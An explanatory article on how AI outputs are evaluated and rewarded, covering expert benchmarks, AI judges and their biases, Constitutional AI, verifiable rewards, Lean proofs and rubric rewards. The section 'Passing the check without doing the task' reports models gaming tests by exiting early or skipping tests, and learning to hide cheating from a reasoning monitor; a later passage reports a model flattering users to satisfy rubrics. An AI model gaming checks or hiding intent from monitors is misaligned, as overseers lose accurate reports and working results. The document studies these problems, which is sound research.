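OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. For each task, graders from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which.

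When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

Experts still disagreed with each other. Two GDPval graders agreed about 71% of the time, roughly as often as OpenAI's annotators had agreed about summaries of Reddit posts. The models also had different strengths, with Claude Opus 4.1 doing especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two accountants can both notice that a spreadsheet looks good and contains a small mistake, and still disagree about which matters more.

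*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human judges decided whether a client would accept each AI agent's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

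Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 5.5 on freelance work, although Arena's voters rated Opus 5.5 three points higher in chat. A difference of 20 percentage points over 240 projects is far too large to be due to chance. It is the clearest sign that the models differ in ability and that the near-tie in chat comes from the prompts and the voters' tastes.

Judges in the original Remote Labor Index study agreed about 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well they would agree on good work, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. With a success rate of 41%, random judges would agree only about 52% of the time, so a high agreement rate would now be much stronger evidence that judges apply similar standards.

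### What expert judgement costs

Unlike Arena's visitors, who vote for free, experts charge by the hour. If a careful comparison takes an hour, it costs $45 at the rate Mercor advertised for copywriters and $400 at the rate recruiters offered civil rights attorneys. The 800 comparisons needed to detect a 53% win rate between two models would then cost between $36,000 and $320,000, with only one expert judging each comparison.

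Expert studies are therefore small. One comparison on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks gives a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points. With that margin, a 60% win rate is enough to distinguish a model from its rival, but a 53% win rate could be due to chance. More graders per task would reduce the effect of individual disagreements, but checking whether a result holds for other kinds of work requires more tasks.

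Most kinds of work still have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to a US government list of jobs and found reasonable coverage of at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations. It estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor sells expert evaluation, so it benefits from pointing out the gap. It acknowledges that leaving out other benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is.

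## Can AI models stand in for human judges?

AI judges, which are language models that compare or score outputs in place of people, can do much of the labelling in training and testing. On many tasks they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and they cost far less. Their reliability varies widely between tasks, so developers still need some human judgements to find out which tasks they are reliable on.

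### How an AI judge makes a choice

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes a typical set-up, in which AI judges compared summaries and chatbot replies. For summaries, the prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and two candidate summaries numbered 1 and 2. It ended with "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one.

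AI judges, especially small ones, can favour an answer because of its position. The team therefore ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives summary A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for A.

That percentage can serve directly as training data for a reward model. If $q$ is the judge's probability for answer A, the loss is

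$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

When $q$ is 0.55, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.2 higher than B. A single human choice of A sets $q$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling as A's lead over B grows. Unlike a single human choice, one query to an AI judge can therefore record a weak preference.

The wording of the prompt makes a modest difference. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing raised its agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Including worked examples often lowered agreement, which fell to 69.8% with eight examples. The size of the judge mattered more, with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 model reaching only 62.7%.

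A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. In Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way over those from a model trained through a reward model 60% of the time, when both used a judge of the same size. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes less accurate as those answers change during training.

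### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022, as part of a method for training a harmless assistant without human labels on harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, even with harmful requests. They then took these steps:

1. The helpful model answered a prompt designed to draw out harm. When the prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app.
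2. The researchers told the model to criticise its own answer according to a written principle. It wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They told it to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They did this four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.
4. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.
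5. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included a random principle. One principle asked which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
6. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

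Crowd workers rated the resulting model significantly more harmless than Anthropic's models trained on human labels. It also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

Part of this gain came from a change in the standard. The workers who supplied the older labels were asked only about harm, and they often rewarded evasive replies. Those who judged the finished models were told that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained why the model objected. The comparison shows that a developer can change the standard by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Because the two groups applied different standards, it doesn't show that an AI judge recognises harm better than people do.

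The method also had problems. Models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases, such as telling people who asked about racism or terrorism that they were "valued". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the team got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

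### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues tested AI labels against human labels for the same task and standard, which Bai and colleagues did not do. Lee's team trained models in the same way on either AI or human labels, and human evaluators compared the resulting models with a baseline model that had no preference training.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred the model to the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
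| Helpful dialogue: how often people preferred the model to the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

People preferred the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is statistically no different from an even split. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

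The judge matched people's choices on 78% of summary pairs and about 70% of dialogue pairs. The 78% isn't directly comparable with the 73% agreement among OpenAI's own researchers, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which are easier. Even the smallest judge, with 62.7% agreement, produced a model that people preferred to the baseline 68% of the time. This may be because many of its errors were random, and random errors seldom change a reward model's ranking.

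These results are good evidence that AI judges can replace crowd workers on fairly simple tasks, but weaker evidence that they can replace experts. Lee and colleagues recommended that carefully trained human experts remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

### What a small number of human labels adds

Lee and colleagues also trained on human and AI labels together and found no improvement over human labels alone. Later studies have had more success by having people label only the cases where the AI judge is likely to be wrong, or by using human labels to measure the judge's errors.

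In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair of responses in a dataset, then trained a reward model on the labels. They ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. Strongly supported labels were usually right, and labels that conflicted with the scores were often wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels that conflict most, sends the next most doubtful pairs to people, then trains a new reward model and repeats the process. On two datasets, it matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

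The Chinese company Skywork AI used human labels to guide its AI judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people carefully checked a set of comparisons, using search engines and running code where necessary. When an AI judge labelled a new pair, its prompt included similar pairs that people had already labelled. After each of eight rounds, the team tested a reward model against the human labels and looked for more pairs like the ones the model got wrong.

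This first stage produced about a million comparisons. A second stage, without more human labelling, brought the total used for training to 26 million. One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. The team also tested the method with parts removed and reports that the results confirmed the importance of the human labels.

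A technique called prediction-powered inference also uses human labels to correct an AI judge's average error. Suppose a judge picks model A over model B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 200 comparisons, the judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 55%. The judge overstates A's win rate by six points, and subtracting those from the original 60% gives a corrected figure of 54%.

This saves only a modest amount of human work. If the AI judge and the people disagree on 20% of the 200 comparisons, the corrected figure has a margin of error of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human judgements alone. The best weighting of the two sources lowers it to about 5.6. Adding a million AI judgements would barely help, because most of the remaining error comes from having so few human ones.

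Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a similar limit for training and propose accepting some of the judge's bias to get around it. When AI labels are practically unlimited, the best weight for the human labels is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the size of the judge's bias, $n$ is the number of human labels in each training step, and $S$ is the variation in the human labels that the AI labels can't predict. The weight ranges from 0, which leaves all of the bias in, to 1, which removes it. With few human labels, the best weight is low because their random error does more harm than the judge's bias. If $B$ is 0.1 and $S$ is 1, the best weight is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900.

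Developers would not need human labels if the AI judge were unbiased, but they need those labels to check whether it is. ABC-Align estimates the quantities in the formula during training. In tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, it did better than earlier methods of combining human and AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also found that correcting for the judge's bias worked better than pooling the two kinds of label.

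### Agreement and bias in testing

AI judges became common in testing after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They found that GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, excluding ties, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *TaP* (2025), which used 300 prompts, agreement between AI judges and people was around 80% and reached 90% for the best match. The AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than the human annotators did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

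Zheng and colleagues also measured three biases:

- **Position.** GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.
- **Length.** The researchers padded answers by repeating a list in different words. Two weaker judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Their own outputs.** Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. The researchers had too little data to tell whether this was real favouritism.

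Those models are old, but Frankel and colleagues still list a preference for long and sycophantic answers among the common biases of AI judges. Averaging a judge's ratings over both orders of the answers addresses position bias. Combining judges from several developers, as Skywork AI did, reduces the influence of any one model's biases. Neither method removes a bias that all the judges share.

Researchers can check for shared biases by having people repeat part of the evaluation. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did this for six comparisons between training methods, and people and the AI judge favoured the same method in all six. Repeating the whole evaluation would have taken about 20,000 human judgements. The check supports the ranking of the methods, but it was too small to show whether the judge estimated the size of the differences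 accurately.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

An 80% agreement rate between an AI judge and human annotators means little unless we know how well another person would have done. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that leaves out each annotator in turn and measures whether that person or the AI judge agrees better with the rest. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

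At least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except the comparisons from MT-Bench, the test set that Zheng and colleagues had used, which was one of ten. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time there, so a model can agree with experts fairly often and still fail the statistical test for replacing them. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when they judged colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

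That test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is rare in large preference datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement. Their method takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the AI judge's label and measures how much agreement changes. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ is the agreement after the replacement, the judge needs

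$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

Agreement here ranges from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). If the human judges' agreement is 0.6, replacing one of them with the AI judge is allowed to lower it by up to 0.04. The researchers repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data, and the AI judge passes if any drop stays within the allowed limit in at least 95% of them.

AI judges passed in 35% of 201 judge-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

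Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. Every judge passed at recognising opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on datasets about persuasion, loneliness or hate speech. On the loneliness data, agreement among people was 0.90, and even the best judge lowered it to 0.61. On MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot comparisons that often divided annotators, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

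The team checked the test on one image dataset with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is less informative when people barely agree with each other. When agreement is below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with people, such as a preference for confident wrong answers.

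### Rare and contested cases

An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other on average and still fail where mistakes matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comparisons involve dangerous requests, and the judge agrees with people on 80% of the ordinary comparisons but on none of the dangerous ones. Its overall agreement is 78.4%, a drop of only 1.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 items has a 13% chance of containing no dangerous requests. A developer who cares about such cases has to collect them deliberately and report the judge's results on them separately.

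Averages also favour judges that follow the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks where annotators choose between categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. If people split 60–40, this judge gives the answer chosen by the 60%, and a model trained on its labels gets no information about the disagreement.

Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. The researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Google's small Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators. A judge can also fail because the data are too noisy to justify a pass, so a failure is a reason to collect more labels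 from that group rather than proof that the judge misrepresents it.

For studies where disagreement itself matters, the team proposes a stricter version that also fails a judge for raising agreement too much, because such a judge makes people look more alike than they are.

### Simulated respondents

A developer might try to recover the missing disagreement by having a model answer as a particular person or a member of a group. Calderon and colleagues note that cognitive scientists already use models to simulate human subjects.

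Such simulations can be fairly accurate when the model has detailed information about the person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use each transcript to answer as that person. On a standard social survey, the models predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Models given only demographic details were less accurate.

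Demographic groups are hard to simulate from a label alone. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) had models answer as members of various demographic groups and compared the results with answers from real members. The simulated answers were less varied than the real ones and often resembled what outsiders think about a group more than what its members said.

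Part of this flattening comes from using only the model's most likely answer. If 60% of a group prefers answer A and a model gives the most likely answer for each of 100 simulated members, all 100 will choose A. Sampling answers in proportion to the model's probabilities restores the 60–40 split, but only if those probabilities are right for the group, and checking that requires answers from real members. The more accurate method could extend what a developer learns from people to new questions, but it needed a long interview with every person it simulated.

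### One-off human input or a continuing need

AI judges depend on people. Anthropic's researchers wrote the 16 principles and admitted choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the models. The judges learned from human text and often from earlier human feedback. But Lee and colleagues' judges had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so a judge doesn't necessarily need RLHF to predict people's choices.

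Defenders of AI judges can reply that people supply these inputs only once. Writing a principle takes the same effort whether a judge applies it a thousand times or a billion. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a person states the goals before training begins, and a language model then does all the labelling. Skywork AI's second stage added about 25 million comparisons without any new human labels.

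The reply is convincing when the judge labels more of the same material, but weaker when the material changes. A model trained against an AI judge tends to find answers that the judge overrates, as also happens with reward models, so a check made before training may not hold afterwards. Each new judge or task also needs its own check. If three annotators each label 100 items, a check takes 300 human labels, so a developer with 1,000 kinds of task would need 300,000, however many outputs the judge then scored.

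Problems with human labels also affect these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that their concerns about unstable preferences apply wherever developers treat people's judgements as the truth, including in Constitutional AI and model evaluation. If annotators would change many of their choices a few days later, an AI judge's disagreement with them may not be a mistake. Developers could have the same people repeat some comparisons to see how much agreement they can reasonably expect from an AI judge.

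## Can a model be trained without people judging its answers?

Developers can train a model without anyone judging its answers if a program can check them, as it can for calculations, software and formal proofs. For most other work, such as medical advice, they can have an AI model score answers against written criteria. People still choose the problems and the criteria, and a model can learn to pass a check without doing what its developers wanted.

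### Rewarding correct answers

Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks. Suppose a model is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model makes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer in a box. A program compares each boxed answer with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Four attempts are correct. The other twelve are wrong, for example because they leave out 1 and 360 and answer 22.

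Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, compares each attempt with the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally trains a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

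A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one attempt in 16 were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, compared with 0.26 for each correct attempt if 15 were correct. When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

This check covers only the final answer, so an attempt with two mistakes that still arrives at 24 gets as much credit as a sound one. One remedy, described in the rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), is to add criteria that penalise false steps. If the reasoning is a formal proof, a program can check each step, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the results as rewards.

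### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known public example of this method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training a pretrained model further without demonstrations or preference data. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, and programs scored them all.

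R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the model's accuracy to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer reasoning and check its own work, though nobody had shown it how. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

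But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also much weaker at open-ended requests than R1, the version DeepSeek made for general use.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
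| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, AI judge) | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests, AI judge) | 53.6% | 92.3% |

DeepSeek used people to make R1 easier to read. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text, a decision it could not have made just by checking whether answers were correct.

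DeepSeek had no rule that could tell a good answer from a bad one in writing and general advice, so it trained R1 to be helpful using a reward model built from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences by judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. In longer runs, the reward model's score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming, a case of over-optimisation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that preference rewards became feasible only after earlier training had made the model's reasoning robust.

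The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% but the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect the preferences of AI judges, since DeepSeek-V3 chose between answers using the same style of prompt as ArenaHard. People also liked R1, which shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature* version) concludes that the key to training a model to reason is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. The results support this for mathematics and programming. They don't show that a model can learn to reason without human input, because the pretraining data contained much human-written mathematics and code. It also included web pages with many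 answers from OpenAI's models, which human feedback had already shaped.

### Proof checkers

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. A proof checker solves this problem for proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used of these languages. Its kernel, a small core program, verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

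*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained with rewards from Lean. The team first trained a model on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Lean had far too few problems for reinforcement learning, so the team used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones, often producing many versions of the same problem.

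AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement. It lost one point for every step, which favoured short proofs. Lean confirmed each success, and the model trained on the results. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry system, it matched a silver medallist's score, although it took days of computing.

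Many of the 80 million translations may have changed the original problem's meaning. This did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem still has a definite answer. A mistranslation matters more when someone announces a proof of a famous conjecture, because they have then proved a different statement.

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates what a checker can settle and what people have to confirm. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known family, lie on a single line. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

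People didn't need to read the proof to know that it was correct. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two programs also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But people had to judge whether Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined that statement carefully.

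The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, is only a few lines long, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that an early version lacked a clause excluding the number 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. Two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

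Other formal statements are much harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, discusses a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure what it proves, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily assume so.

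### Passing the check without doing the task

Most automatic checks are weaker than a proof checker. Software tests, for example, cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. If a program fails on 2% of inputs, it has an 82% chance of passing ten random tests and a 13% chance of passing 100. A model rewarded for passing can learn to write programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

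When DeepSeek prepared programming problems for R1, it had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases, including very large and awkward inputs. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed faults in known wrong solutions. This method works for competition problems because they come with many past submissions, which new software lacks.

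A model may also interfere with the tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model trained on programming tasks. During training, the model found that it could end the program before the tests ran and still get credit for passing. It also learned to have tests skipped. Both tricks spread across many tasks, including some where an honest solution was possible.

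The model's reasoning often included its plan to cheat. An AI monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who rely on this kind of monitor therefore have a reason to keep its judgments out of the reward.

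Even Lean has had a bug that could let through a false proof, as Xena notes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community used several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which had been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Few developers could check every answer in training this carefully.

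### Rubrics as rewards

No program can check whether medical advice is good, but a physician can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. An AI judge then decides which of these criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total of the criteria met is the model's reward.

Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain for an hour, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
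|---|---|
| Tells the person to call emergency services now | +10 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as breathlessness | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +5 |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 |

An answer that urges the person to call and uses plain language scores 15 out of 20 points, or 75%. A friendly answer in plain language that asks about symptoms but suggests waiting scores 2 points, or 10%. The friendlier tone might sway an annotator comparing the two answers, but the rubric sets in advance how much tone counts.

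OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to large-scale testing. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for them. The benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check whether an answer meets each criterion for its conversation.

OpenAI checked these decisions against physicians' own on a set of widely applicable criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians better than the average physician did in five of seven areas, such as emergencies and requests that lack context. This is good evidence that a model can apply a clear medical criterion about as well as a physician. It doesn't show that the physicians chose the right criteria or weights, which the model uses without evaluating them.

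Physicians could also write useful criteria for answers they could no longer improve. When OpenAI showed them answers from its September 2024 models, they wrote better ones, but they didn't improve on answers from its April 2025 models. People may therefore be able to write useful criteria for some time after models become better than people at meeting them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics in training. A language model wrote a rubric for each question from the question and a reference answer, labelling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. The team then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, it scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that simply rated each answer on a scale. The rubric method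 also did at least as well as rewards based on similarity to the reference answer.

Both the training and the test used AI judges and rubrics, so part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that kind of judge. Physicians didn't compare the finished models' answers. The method saved the work of writing criteria by hand, but it still benefited from knowledge outside the model, since rubrics that a model wrote without the reference answers were less useful in training.

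A model can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found that their model began to open answers by praising the user's question and to comment on how good its own answers were. They studied these behaviours and wrote another rubric to penalise them.

Newer methods have models update the rubrics during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) uses a language model to compare answers from the model in training with those from a reference model and turn the differences into new criteria. Adding these criteria improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. In EvoLM, a 2026 method cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the rubrics and the model evolve together.

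These methods rely on the fact that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A model may recognise that an answer leaves out a question about allergies, even if its own answers often leave it out too. But if the model hasn't learned that two drugs interact dangerously, both its answer and its rubric will probably omit the danger. More of this training wouldn't reveal the gap, and neither would a second copy of the same model, but a pharmacist might notice it immediately.

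Rubrics can supplement automatic checks or replace them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a study that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either type of reward alone.

### Learning from consequences

A physician who writes a rubric has to predict which advice will help patients. An AI system could instead learn from what happens to the patients. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to "human prejudgement", in which people rate an output before anyone has seen its effects. They argue that a model trained on such ratings can't discover strategies whose value its raters don't recognise.

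Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn over long periods from measurable effects of their actions, such as a student's exam results or a user's heart rate. People can supply some of these measurements, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good. This differs from asking an expert to approve the recipe, because the expert is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

AlphaProof, which Silver helped to build, supports part of this argument. It started with human proofs and went far beyond them by learning from its own attempts. Earlier systems surpassed people at chess and Go in a similar way. But the rules of chess define winning, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid. No similar test exists for whether advice has good effects, and those effects can take years to appear. Learning by trial and error may also be unacceptable when the errors harm patients.

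A critic can also object that someone must choose which consequences count. Suppose a user asks an agent to help them get fitter. If the agent is rewarded for the user's daily step count, it may encourage them to walk on an injured ankle. Adding sleep and heart rate to the reward helps, but someone must then decide how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. No one can work that out from the measurements, because it depends on what the user wants.

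Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection. They propose that users' feedback should adjust which measurements the reward includes and how much each one counts. If the user complains about the ankle, the system changes the reward, and the agent returns to learning from measurements. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a great deal of automatic learning. People would still set the standard without doing most of the labelling, although users can correct only the problems they notice.

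Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a similar division of labour in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one of their examples, a traffic system rewarded for average speed can raise the average by having cars block the entrances to a motorway, which keeps other cars off the road.

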